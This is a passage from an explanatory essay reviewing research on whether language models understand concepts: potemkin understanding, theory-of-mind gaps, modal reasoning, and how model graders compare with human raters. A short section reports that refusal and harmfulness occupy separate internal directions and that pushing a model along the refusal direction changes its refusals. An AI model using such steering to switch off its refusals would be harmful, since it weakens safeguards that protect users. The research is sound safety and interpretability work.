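The models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still got an average of 27.5 per cent of classifications wrong, and failed 40 per cent of generating tasks and 40 per cent of editing tasks. The reported failure rate for classifying is 0.55 because a model that guesses will classify half the examples correctly, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 mean "no better than guessing". They did not double the rates for the other two tasks, so the 0.55 is not directly comparable with them.

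Undoing the doubling and averaging over the seven models gives these failure rates for each subject:

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at recognising examples from game theory and worst at producing them, while for psychological biases it was the other way round. That would be odd if the failures came mainly from missing concepts, since lacking a concept should make a model worse at both tasks.

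The difference probably has more to do with the tasks. One game theory task asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A person could understand Pareto optimality and still get that wrong. Each model also produced only one example per concept. For the biases, the models classified examples from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority's answer counted as correct. If they split two to one, a model marked wrong had agreed with one of the experts.

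### Would people do better?

Some students pass exams by memorising definitions and standard problems that they can't apply. This is a serious objection to the study, because it means that a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding even in people. A model that defines the sunk cost fallacy and then misses an example of it may be failing as a student would. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, but they offer selected examples of failures that they think nobody who understood the concept would make.

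They considered whether a definition is too short a test. In a simulation, they also required models to classify several examples correctly, then checked whether the models could answer ten further questions. The longer tests helped only modestly. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard. A student who is right 90 per cent of the time would manage it only about one time in three (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

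The opening example is also less strange than the paper suggests. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised, when asked, that it didn't rhyme. According to the paper, no human would give this combination of answers, but people can often hear that a line of verse is wrong without being able to write a better one. GPT-4o's recognition of its own mistake is also some evidence that it had the concept of rhyme and failed to use it while writing.

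Even so, a correct definition was weak evidence that these models would use the concept correctly in the next task, however well people would have done. So the developer shouldn't trust her grader just because it gives an excellent definition of "misleading". Definitions may be better evidence for current models, but nobody seems to have repeated the study on them.

### Checking a model against itself

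A model that misuses a word may have a consistent concept that differs from ours, or no consistent concept at all. To tell which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They then asked the same model, in a separate query, whether each item was an example.

On average, the models contradicted themselves 11 per cent of the time (the paper gives double this figure, 0.22). GPT-4o did so in 32 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31 per cent. In game theory, Claude contradicted itself slightly more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance. But o3-mini, which reasons through a problem before answering, contradicted itself in only 1.5 per cent of cases.

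GPT-4o's contradictions are hard to fit into the formal theory, which describes a model by a single interpretation f. If GPT-4o sorts a string one way when writing it and another way when judging it, no single f describes what it does. A model can also be consistent without sharing the human concept. A model grader that uses "misleading" to mean "contains a false statement" would write false statements as its examples, later recognise them as misleading, and get a perfect score.

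The researchers also devised a more general check that needs no prepared examples. They start with a question from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, that the model has answered correctly. The model writes five related questions, answers each one, and writes a second version of each answer with a subtle error. It then grades all the answers without being told which ones it altered. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked that answer wrong.

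The models' grades differed from the expected grades 31 per cent of the time (0.62 after doubling). Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding. If a model marks its own answer wrong, either the answer or the mark is mistaken, and the model will also fail to notice some wrong answers. This reasoning gives a lower bound on mistakes, but not every mistake is a misunderstood concept. Arithmetic slips also count, as do correct answers with sloppy explanations, because the models were instructed to pass an answer only if the reasoning was completely correct.

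The two checks also rank the models very differently, so they can't both be good measures of how coherent a model's concepts are. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest error rate of the nine models on the exam-based check, at 18 per cent, but was one of the two worst at recognising its own examples. o3-mini had error rates of 33 per cent on the exam-based check and 1.5 per cent on its own examples.

### From what someone believes to what she does

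*SimpleToM* (2024) tests models with several questions about the same short story, which makes it easier to see what has gone wrong. ("ToM" stands for "theory of mind", psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states.) In each story, someone doesn't know something important. For example, a shopper might pick up a sealed packet of biscuits that has mould inside. The model has to say whether she is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the biscuits or report them, and whether paying would be reasonable. The leading models of 2024 were much better at identifying what people knew than at predicting or judging what they did.

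In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) gave these stories to three smaller open models. Llama 3.1 8B identified what the character knew 99.4 per cent of the time, but it predicted her behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time and judged it correctly only 26.2 per cent. Every question has two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get about half the behaviour questions right. Llama did much worse, so it must have been making the same mistake repeatedly, even though its average score of 51.5 per cent is close to what guessing would produce. It probably predicted that the shopper would report the mould, as a reader of the story would. Saxena and colleagues found errors like this when they read the models' answers.

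So Llama could label the shopper "unaware", but it didn't conclude that she would act as if the biscuits were fine, which is the inference that makes the label useful. By Brandom's standard, this is a gap in its grasp of what being unaware means. The 99.4 per cent score may also overstate Llama's ability to tell what a character knows. The stories are built around something the character doesn't know, so a model that always answered "not aware" would score about as well.

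A reminder about the character's state of mind raised Llama's behaviour score to 63.2 per cent. The researchers raised it to 69.7 per cent by also adjusting a small part of the model just before each question, using an answered question about a similar story. Putting the answered question in the prompt instead raised the behaviour score to 66.0 per cent, but lowered the judgement score from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. The effect of the reminder suggests that Llama can draw the right conclusion but often doesn't. Saxena and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation, because the help may supply something the model lacked. Even 69.7 per cent is not very good for questions with two possible answers.

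The gap also depends on the test. On another set of stories, OpenToM, it was never more than 8.5 percentage points. On a third set, where people's beliefs change over time, one model did 7.3 points better at applying beliefs than at identifying them. The largest model tested had 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the most capable models have the same problem.

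### Calculating in an unfamiliar world

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tested more capable models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The models read ten to twelve everyday observations from a world with different laws of physics. They had to work out the rules, restate them so that someone else could apply them, predict what would happen in new cases, and review their work for mistakes. Each step took place in a new session. Zhang also banned words such as "acceleration" and "energy" so that the models couldn't simply recite a textbook. Each model attempted each world five times.

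In one world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration (F = mv), so a block moves at full speed as soon as someone starts pulling it and stops as soon as the pull ends. In 45 numerical predictions about this world, the models never used the familiar law, F = ma, to calculate the size of a change.

They had more trouble in Decay World, where anything that can be measured directly shrinks by 1 per cent a second, whether it is the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a cup or the spin of a top. All 60 numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 were wrong about the amount. Most often, the model treated energy as the thing that decays and calculated everything else from that. To see what difference this makes, take a spring that swings 10 cm to either side. After 100 seconds in Decay World, its swing is

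10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 cm

In ordinary physics, the energy of a spring is proportional to the square of its swing. If its energy fell by 1 per cent a second, the swing would be

10 × √(0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 6.1 cm

The models clearly learned the new law and then calculated with the old one in only 3 of the 15 runs. In those three, the model worked out the rules and restated them correctly, then failed on predictions. In the other twelve, the model had already made a mistake about the rules, for example by missing that one rate applies to everything. In one of these, Gemini failed both the working-out and restating steps but still got every prediction right.

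In the F = mv world, the models were better at applying the rules than at stating them. Their predictions passed in 14 of 15 runs, but their statements of the rules passed at both steps in only 9. So a developer who tested only definitions might reject a model that uses a concept well, or accept one that uses it badly.

Zhang's other world followed Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and each substance moves towards its natural place. Claude once avoided the banned word "density" but still used the concept, writing "heavier per equal volume". A search for banned words would have missed this, just as comparing labels misses cases where graders use the same word for different things.

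The models were also bad at finding their own mistakes. Across the three worlds, there were 30 runs in which the model had made at least one error by the time it reviewed its work. In 22 of them, it reported no errors. This suggests that asking a grader whether it has followed its own definition may not reveal its mistakes.

Zhang did not test people, and a physics student might well use the concept of energy too. Decay World also keeps the rest of ordinary mechanics, so it is not always obvious which familiar relations still hold.

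### "If", "might" and "must"

The most direct way to compare inferential roles is to ask which inferences a model accepts. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with 29 models. For instance, they asked whether "If Alex finished the race, then Chris finished the race" and "Chris did not finish the race" together imply "Alex did not finish the race", which they do. They wrote twenty versions of each inference with ordinary words and twenty with nonsense words, such as "blimmed" and "zargled", so that knowledge of the subject couldn't help.

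The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, was right 89.5 per cent of the time on inferences whose status nobody disputes. Most models improved when they reasoned step by step, but even the best still made some systematic mistakes.

The models mostly used "if" as ordinary speakers do, not as introductory logic books define it. In those books, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false or Q is true. Under this definition, if a match will light when struck, it will also light when struck after being soaked in water. People reject this inference, and so did most of the models.

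They did worse with "might" and "must". From "Either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden" and "It's not the case that he must be in the garden", the GPT-4 models inferred that Fido is inside. People generally don't, since we may not know where he is. When the second premise was "Fido might not be in the garden", the same models refused to infer that he is inside. But they also accepted that "might not" implies "it's not the case that he must", so they should have drawn the same conclusion from both pairs of premises. They often gave inconsistent answers even when they got all three questions in one conversation, and the order of the questions made a large difference.

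This is a bigger problem for a tester than an ordinary disagreement between a model and a person. No fixed meanings for "might" and "must" would make all three answers correct, so the model doesn't give the words one stable role that she can compare with their human one. Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralise from the simple valid pattern "P or Q; not Q; therefore P". The version with "it's not the case that he must" looks like that pattern, but the one with "might not" doesn't.

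Something similar may explain how the models handled McGee's puzzle about modus ponens. Holliday and colleagues replaced Reagan, Carter and Anderson with basketball teams and asked the models whether the conclusion must be likely when one premise is certain and the other is likely. (In the election example, the conclusion isn't likely.) The models that had done best on the other inferences all answered yes when they responded directly, and most still answered yes surprisingly often after reasoning step by step.

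The human answers in this comparison come from what philosophers and linguists have reported, not from an experiment. Holliday and colleagues point out that ordinary people might also make mistakes, some perhaps like the models'.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, ran a larger test with newer models and added the word "probably". If Savir is probably going to be at the party, it follows that he might be there, but not that he is certain to be. Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions where "yes" was correct and its accuracy on questions where "no" was correct. A model that always answers "yes" scores 0, and one that guesses scores about 0.5. Only 9 of 29 models beat 0.5. The best, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.675, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.57.

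These scores understate how well the strongest models reason. On questions without a negation, Gemma accepted 98 per cent of the valid inferences and rejected 98 per cent of the invalid ones. Opus accepted 89 per cent of the valid ones and rejected 87 per cent of the invalid ones, although the researchers had turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. The low scores came mostly from negated questions, and the wording of those questions made a large difference. Opus was right 78 per cent of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 21 per cent when it used "not correct" or "not valid". As Hasan and colleagues acknowledge, "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like an invitation to agree.

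The answer key also has a problem. If Savir might be at the party, is it false that he will probably be there? The key counts "yes" as correct because "probably" doesn't follow from "might". But a conclusion that doesn't follow can still be true, and someone who might come may also be likely to come, so "no" is at least as good an answer. When the question was whether it was valid or invalid to conclude something, which avoids this confusion, Gemma's accuracy rounded to 100 per cent. Hasan and colleagues didn't test people, who might have been nearly as confused as the models by "Does it not follow that...?"

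## Do human and model graders apply the same concept when they share a rubric?

Two graders who share a rubric can give equal scores for different reasons, or respond to the same thing but give unequal scores because one is stricter. Suppose a rubric asks how misleading an answer about the sleeping pill is, from 0 to 10. The answers differ only in whether they leave out the falls and whether they get the year of approval wrong. The human grader adds 6 points for the omission and 2 for the wrong year. A lenient model adds 3 and 1, and a literal model adds 2 and 6.

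| Answer | Person | Lenient model | Literal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the falls | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gets the year wrong | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Does both | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Does neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The literal model and the person both give the worst answer an 8, but the model does so mostly because of the year. The lenient model never matches the person's score on a flawed answer, though it weighs the two flaws in the same proportion as she does. Both models are off by 2 points on average, so a developer can't use average error to choose between them. The developer could correct the lenient model's scores by doubling them, but rescaling won't correct the literal model's scores because they rank the answers in a different order from the person's.

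### Separating reasons from strictness

Chun (2026), in *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, looked for both kinds of mismatch in ratings of social media comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a large collection that people had judged. Chun had 40 language models score 3,032 of the comments from −5 (strongly harmful to the group the comment is about) to +5 (strongly supportive). This gave 522,292 observations across 50 target groups.

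Chun placed each comment on six scales for moral concerns, such as care and purity, from a psychological theory called moral foundations theory. For each target group, let R be a list of six weights showing how strongly each concern predicts people's ratings, and let C be the same list for one model. Two measures compare the lists:

orientation = ½ · (1 + (R · C) / (|R| |C|))

calibration error = √(Σ (Cₖ − Rₖ)² / 6)

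Orientation is 1 when a model weighs the concerns in the same proportions as people, however strongly it reacts. Calibration error is the typical difference between the model's weight for a concern and people's weight for it. Our example has two weights instead of six, and the person's are (6, 2). The lenient model, with (3, 1), has an orientation of 1 and a calibration error of 2.2. The literal model, with (2, 6), has an orientation of 0.8 and a calibration error of 4.

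The models' scores were closest to people's where orientation was high and calibration error was low. Chun also calculated both measures for individual human annotators, and concludes that the two vary together in people but largely independently in models. An orientation 0.1 higher typically went with a calibration error 0.13 lower in people, but only 0.03 lower in models. Chun's explanation is that people learn what to care about and how strongly to react at the same time, whereas models learn moral concepts from text and learn how strongly to react in later training.

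The figures support this conclusion less well than they seem to. A steep slope means that one measure changes a lot with the other, but it doesn't mean that the two are closely linked. Orientation accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in people's calibration error and 76 per cent of the variation in models', so by that standard the link is closer in models. The two measures also overlap, because expanding the square gives

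6 · (calibration error)² = (|C| − |R|)² + 4 |R| |C| (1 − orientation)

Only the first term on the right is about overall strength. The literal model reacts as strongly as the person (both lists have a length of 6.3), yet it has a larger calibration error than the lenient one. Because of the second term, longer lists produce a steeper slope. Noise tends to make lists longer, and a single annotator's list is probably noisier than a model's because it rests on fewer ratings. So the steeper slope for people may reflect the amount of data more than how they learned their morals.

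Chun is most concerned about cases where orientation and calibration error are both low, and calls the model "confidently wrong" in these cases. Of the 13 models that looked well aligned on their median results, 12 had at least one such target group. But according to the equation, both measures can be low only if the weights are small, which means that the six concerns hardly predict that group's ratings. The proportions of very small weights are difficult to estimate, so some of these cases may be noise.

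The distinction still helps in deciding how to repair a grader. Differences in strictness are fairly easy to correct, and *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports that a few human-labelled examples can bring model graders closer to people. Some of the disagreement may come from the grading scale rather than the graders. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that models agreed with people most on a 0 to 5 scale.

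### How the labels relate to one another

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used a method from educational testing, called Rasch measurement, to place people and models on one scale of strictness. They worked with the same corpus, in which 11,143 people had answered ten questions about the comments they read, such as whether a comment was disrespectful, insulting, dehumanising or hate speech. The method assumes that when rater j answers question i about comment n,

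log(P(level k) / P(level k − 1)) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hateful a comment has to be before raters tend to agree with that question, α is the rater's threshold, and τ is an adjustment for the level. If a rater's threshold falls by 0.69, the odds of her choosing the higher of two neighbouring levels double for every question and comment. So if a model and a person differed only in strictness, changing α would remove the whole difference.

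Strictness explained part of it. All nine models in the main comparison, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, had lower thresholds than the median person, so they flagged comments more readily. Sachdeva and Boudol ranked the comments by hatefulness using only the models' answers, and this ranking correlated at 0.92 with the one based on people's answers. As with the answers about pills and tax, easy distinctions raise this correlation, because the corpus runs from supportive remarks to calls for genocide.

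But the models' leniency varied by question. They were even more likely to call a comment hate speech than their general thresholds would predict, and mostly less likely to say that it was dehumanising, violent or genocidal. After reading the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models take the severe questions more literally than people do and apply the overall label more broadly. For conceptual role semantics, this difference matters more than strictness because it affects how the labels support one another. If a model calls a comment hate speech, we have less reason than we would with a person to expect that it would also call the comment dehumanising.

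The models' thresholds also depended on whom a comment was about. All nine flagged comments about Muslims more readily than people did, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than people did. Four of the less capable models became stricter when the questions came in reverse order, even though the order doesn't change what the questions mean.

Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026), in *Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations*, found that ratings by older models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families correlated strongly with people's on whether a comment insulted, humiliated or attacked someone. On respect, sentiment and hate speech, the models' ratings tended to be high where people's were low. Jradi and colleagues describe the first group of questions as about explicit behaviour and the second as evaluative. These results may suggest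 that the models could recognise an insult but did not understand respect.

If a model had no concept of respect, its ratings should be unrelated to people's, but they are consistently opposite. A thermometer with its numbers printed upside down still responds to temperature. Jradi and colleagues could predict up to 71 per cent of the variation in people's overall hate speech scores by combining a model's ratings of the separate attributes.

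The inversion may come partly from how the corpus numbers its answers. A higher number always means more hateful, so a high number for respect means the comment was *dis*respectful. A model that gave high numbers to respectful comments would seem to have the concept backwards. The numbering could also explain the result for sentiment, though it is a less obvious explanation for the hate speech result. Sachdeva and Boudol gave newer models the corpus's questions word for word and found that respect and insult were about as far apart on the models' scale as on people's.

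### The same verdict for different reasons

Researchers can also ask graders why they chose a label. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts on 500 short moral cases from seven models and five people, with three people judging each case. For many of the cases, the graders also chose their reasons from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority's verdict about 88 or 89 per cent of the time.

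In one case, a driver says he doesn't have to pay at a toll booth because he stole the car. Every human and model grader rejected the excuse. Two of the three people said it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models chose "morally wrong" as their main reason. This difference could lead graders to disagree about another excuse. A grader who thinks it is irrelevant how the driver got the car should also reject "because I borrowed this car", but a grader who objected only to the theft might accept it.

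However, another case suggests that the models would reject an excuse even if it didn't involve theft. Someone says they don't have to walk the dog soon because they walked him yesterday. All the people rejected this excuse as irrelevant. Several models also rejected it, but again chose "morally wrong" as the reason, although there is nothing wrong with having walked a dog yesterday. Perhaps these models use "morally wrong" for any bad excuse, and so may have had much the same reason as the people but labeled it differently. Reasons chosen from a list are labels too, so comparing them raises the same problem as comparing verdicts.

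The human baseline shows that people also disagreed with one another about reasons. The first two rows of the table show what share of the principles chosen by at least one grader were chosen by both. The other two rows show how often graders chose the same reason.

| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles that make an action wrong | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
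| Principles that bear on an excuse | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Main reason for judging an excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Reason for judging what someone deserves | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

A person and a model agreed 83 to 89 per cent as much as two people did, so the models' reasons were not very far from the human range. But the remaining differences were systematic. When judging excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38 per cent of the time), whereas the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time. Models also mentioned the duty to keep promises less often than people did. Cotoranu (2026), in *Beyond Agreement*, found a similar uniformity among models in a small study of 71 technical explanations. Two models justified their ratings in more similar terms than two cybersecurity experts did, and the experts' justifications varied even when they gave the same rating.

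A grader's stated reasons may not be what led to its verdict, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge. A better test is to change a detail of the case and see whether the verdict changes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a test of whether changes of context that moved people's judgments also moved models'. How well a model matched people on the original cases was only partly related to how well it matched their shifts. Some models shifted as people did for one kind of change but not for another.

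### Why agreement between models is not enough

Since human ratings are expensive, a developer might ask several models to grade the same answers and trust the scores if they agree. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is safe, using 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each answer. They judged how acceptable the language was, whether the answer contained hallucinations (made-up claims), and whether it met the task's checkable requirements. The first three columns of figures in this table show average correlations between pairs of graders.

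| Question | Two people | Two models | A person and a model | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Task requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

On the first two questions, models agreed with one another about as much as people did, but models and people agreed much less. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the models share a standard that differs from the human one.

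The last column roughly estimates how closely the two standards correlate. It assumes that people share one standard and models share another, and that each grader's score is their group's standard plus individual noise. If the two standards were the same, the correlation between a person and a model would be the square root of the correlation between two people times the correlation between two models. For acceptable language, this would be √(0.36 × 0.36), or 0.36. The actual figure is 0.21, and dividing it by 0.36 gives an estimated correlation of 0.58 between the standards. For task requirements the estimate is 0.83, so the models came much closer to people where graders could check the answer, although a difference remained.

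Averaging the scores of several models removes their individual noise but keeps whatever they have in common. To see how much this helps, Mukherjee and colleagues held out one person at a time and compared both that person and the models with the average of the other two people. The correlations given here are the cosines of the angles they report. For acceptable language, the held-out person correlated with that average at about 0.43 and a single model at about 0.25. Adding more models raised the correlation, but they estimate that it would reach only about 0.40 even with an unlimited number.

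That looks close to 0.43, but it compares a panel of models with one person. If we averaged grades from an unlimited number of people instead, the correlation should be about 0.73, according to the formula for averages. So the developer would probably learn more about the human standard by hiring a few more people than by adding any number of similar models.

In a second set of ratings, on medical advice, three open models at first used only about a third of the range that people used. Training on human ratings widened their range to slightly more than people's, but brought the pattern of their scores hardly any closer to the human pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues did get some improvement by showing one model human-rated examples while it graded.

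We shouldn't attribute all of this gap to different concepts. The answers were in languages such as Odia and Kannada, and a model that reads a language badly will misjudge what is acceptable in it even if it knows what "acceptable" means. The gap also varied a lot between languages, from large in Bengali to almost absent in Telugu.

### What a rubric leaves unsaid

Human and model graders may also differ because people know things about a rubric that its text doesn't mention. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared model graders with human labels on nine collections of material. Three graders were language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), and two were decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer and no explanation. On all seven collections with graded levels, the models agreed with one another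 more than with the human labels.

The largest shortfall was on essays by people learning English. Of the human labels, 36 per cent were in the top two of five levels, but none of the three language models gave those levels more than about 4 per cent of the time. The models matched the human label 14 to 30 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a single rater measured against the others. On chemistry answers, which were graded on whether they contained particular points, the models were right 76 to 79 per cent of the time. But these were yes-or-no questions, so guessing would be right much more often than with five levels.

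Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions that weren't in the text the models saw. For example, level 5 on the grammar scale describes the writing as native-like. An experienced rater may know that a native-like essay can contain a few slips, while a model may expect none. This suggests that models match human raters most closely when a level describes something visible in the text, such as a missing step in a calculation, and less closely when it depends on what raters have learned to tolerate.

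Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory because they thought of it after seeing the errors, and one result counts against it. Perplexity's Decider, a decision model, read the same text as the other models and matched the human labels on the essays 51 per cent of the time, as often as a human rater did. It may have learned the conventions from human-labelled training data, but they haven't explained the result. Nearly half of the essay labels also fell exactly between two levels, and rounding them up made the models seem harsher than they were.

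The people and the models did not use quite the same rubric. The people followed each collection's original instructions, while the models read versions that Rao and Callison-Burch had written. To test their explanation, the researchers propose giving the models sample essays for each level, replacing "native-like" with a description of features a reader can see, and asking untrained people to grade with the models' version of the rubric. If those people also marked the essays too low, the rubric would be at fault rather than the models' concept of good grammar.

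A model can also match people's labels without judging the quality that the rubric names. One of the collections contained answers by ChatGPT and Reddit users to questions from a Reddit forum. The language models matched the labels 65 to 72 per cent of the time, more often than individual raters matched one another. But a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the labels 68 per cent of the time, so the models could have scored about as well by recognising ChatGPT's style.

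Style can also lower a score meant to measure something else. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) used 116 answers by German secondary-school students to a physics question. Two astronauts lose radio contact on a spacewalk, and one can't hear the other shout until they press their helmets together. The students had to explain why. The answer is that sound can't travel through empty space but can travel through the helmets. An expert had rated each student's understanding from 0 to 2 and, separately, their word choice and sentence structure from 0 to 4. Spelling mistakes did not count.

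Feser and Tschisgale then scored the students' understanding with GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and nine smaller systems trained on the expert's scores. Agreement with the expert ranged from 67 to 78 per cent. All eleven systems were more likely to mark an answer too low if its wording was weaker. For each point lost on wording, the odds of too low a score rose by a factor of 1.3 to 3.9. Doubling the odds would raise a 10 per cent chance of too low a score to 18 per cent. The link was statistically significant in only five of the systems, and because all eleven scored the same answers, their results aren't independent.

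GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini used a rubric for scoring understanding, but their scores probably also reflected how clearly students wrote. Earlier studies had found the same bias in science teachers. So these models may apply "understands" much as a busy teacher does, even though they differ from the expert who attributed the student's clumsy sentence to a language problem. The expert may also have sometimes been too generous, since a grader can only infer what a student understands from what she wrote.

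### Harm inside the model

With a model, we can also look at how it represents a concept internally. A chatbot's refusal to follow an instruction doesn't necessarily show that it considers the instruction harmful, because researchers have found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in the vectors of language models. They tested this by changing the vectors, much as we imagined doing for "misleading". Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction could make it treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its judgment about the harm.

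So refusals alone can't show which requests a model classes as harmful. A developer who compared a chatbot's refusals with people's ratings of harm would be comparing what the chatbot does with what people think, and people also do things they consider harmful. In conceptual role semantics, the step from "this is harmful" to "I won't do it" is part of a concept's role, so refusal is still relevant to the concept, but a tester should check that step and the judgment of harm separately.

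Training on people's labels may also change what a model outputs without changing how it organises the cases. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, start from prototype theory, the psychological theory that people organise concepts around central examples. Stealing someone's savings, for example, is a more typical case of theft than keeping a borrowed pen. They studied 23 language models and found that the internal representations often failed to separate opposed moral categories or to reflect which cases were more typical within a category. Larger models had the same problem.

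They then compared two ways of training a model on the same 251,334 human moral annotations. The usual method trains the model to output the judgments people gave. The other method adjusted the model's internal representations so that cases people categorised alike were closer together, without training it on any responses.

| | Training on judgments | Training on categories |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit moral judgments | Learned the intended ones | Improved more modestly |
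| Internal organisation of moral categories | Changed little | Moved towards people's |
| Resistance to adversarial requests | Got worse | Improved consistently |

A developer who checked only the labels would probably prefer the first model, although the second organises moral cases more as people do and is harder to mislead with an unfamiliar description of a harmful request. Li, Teng and colleagues changed the model's internal structure and then observed what it did, so their result is better evidence that this structure matters than a correlation between a model's vectors and people's ratings would be. The result doesn't show that the second model draws the same conclusions as people do from calling something "harmful" or "unfair".

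### Whose use is the standard?

People disagree even when they share a rubric, so a model's score depends on which people we compare it with. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), three experts and two student assistants used the same detailed instructions as the models to decide whether each of 150 passages moralised. The experts agreed with one another more than the students did, and the models' labels were closer to the students' than to the experts'.

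That doesn't settle who was right. One of the experts led the project and the other two had worked on it for over a year, so they may have agreed partly because they had developed conventions together. If those conventions weren't in the instructions, the students and the models had only the written text to go on.

Developers often avoid the choice by taking a majority vote, but a vote hides how the minority uses a word, as it would for the 40 graders who disagreed with the other 60 about "misleading". In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues collected many people's judgments on each of 1,618 real moral dilemmas and found that models reproduced those judgments only where people largely agreed. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska modelled how nearly 700 annotators disagreed about the moral values in texts, instead of treating the majority as correct. Modelling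 the disagreement gives a better picture of what people think, but someone still has to decide how the grader should label the cases they disagree about.

The choice of grader should depend on what the label is for. Feser and Tschisgale had good reason to prefer a trained expert to an ordinary teacher, because they wanted to know what students understood and the expert had learned to look past the students' wording. Expertise can be a disadvantage when the label is "misleading". A pharmacist is the right person to say how dangerous the sleeping pill is for a man of 78, but she may notice that the answer mentions falls only in people under 60 and ask about everyone else. His daughter might not notice the gap. To find out whether the answer misleads readers like the daughter, the developer should show it to people who know as little about drug trials as she does and ask them whether the pill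 is safe for him. A majority vote would count the answer as clear even if 40 in 100 were misled and said yes.

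## Can two users of a word match in use and still refer to different things?

A British nurse and an American nurse read a leaflet that tells patients to drink a pint of water with each dose of a medicine. Both infer that a patient should drink half a quart, or an eighth of a gallon. But a British pint is 568 millilitres and an American pint is 473, so the nurses would pour different amounts. They relate "pint", "quart" and "gallon" to one another in exactly the same way, but use the words to refer to different quantities.

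A tester could find this out by asking about millilitres. The philosopher Hilary Putnam described a case in which no question the tester could ask would reveal the difference.

### Twin Earth

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that looks just like ours, but where the liquid in the rivers and taps is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. Suppose nobody on either planet knows any chemistry yet. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth both infer from "This is water" that the stuff is good to drink, freezes in winter and puts out fires. According to Putnam, the first woman's word "water" refers to H₂O and her double's refers to XYZ.

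Speakers on Earth and Twin Earth believe the same things, so their beliefs can't explain why "water" refers to a different liquid on each planet. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain the difference by the word's history. People on Earth have always used "water" for the liquid around them, which is H₂O, and people on Twin Earth have always used it for XYZ. Philosophers call this view externalism, because it makes reference depend partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Putnam's argument was about words, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* notes that philosophers have widely applied it to thoughts too.

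Mandelkern and Linzen argue that scientists discovered that water was H₂O without changing what the word "water" meant. They therefore reject the view that the word referred to both liquids before chemistry and that people narrowed its reference later. But Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, say that people did revise the word's reference when they learned water's composition. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, the two women may have been talking about the same thing until then.

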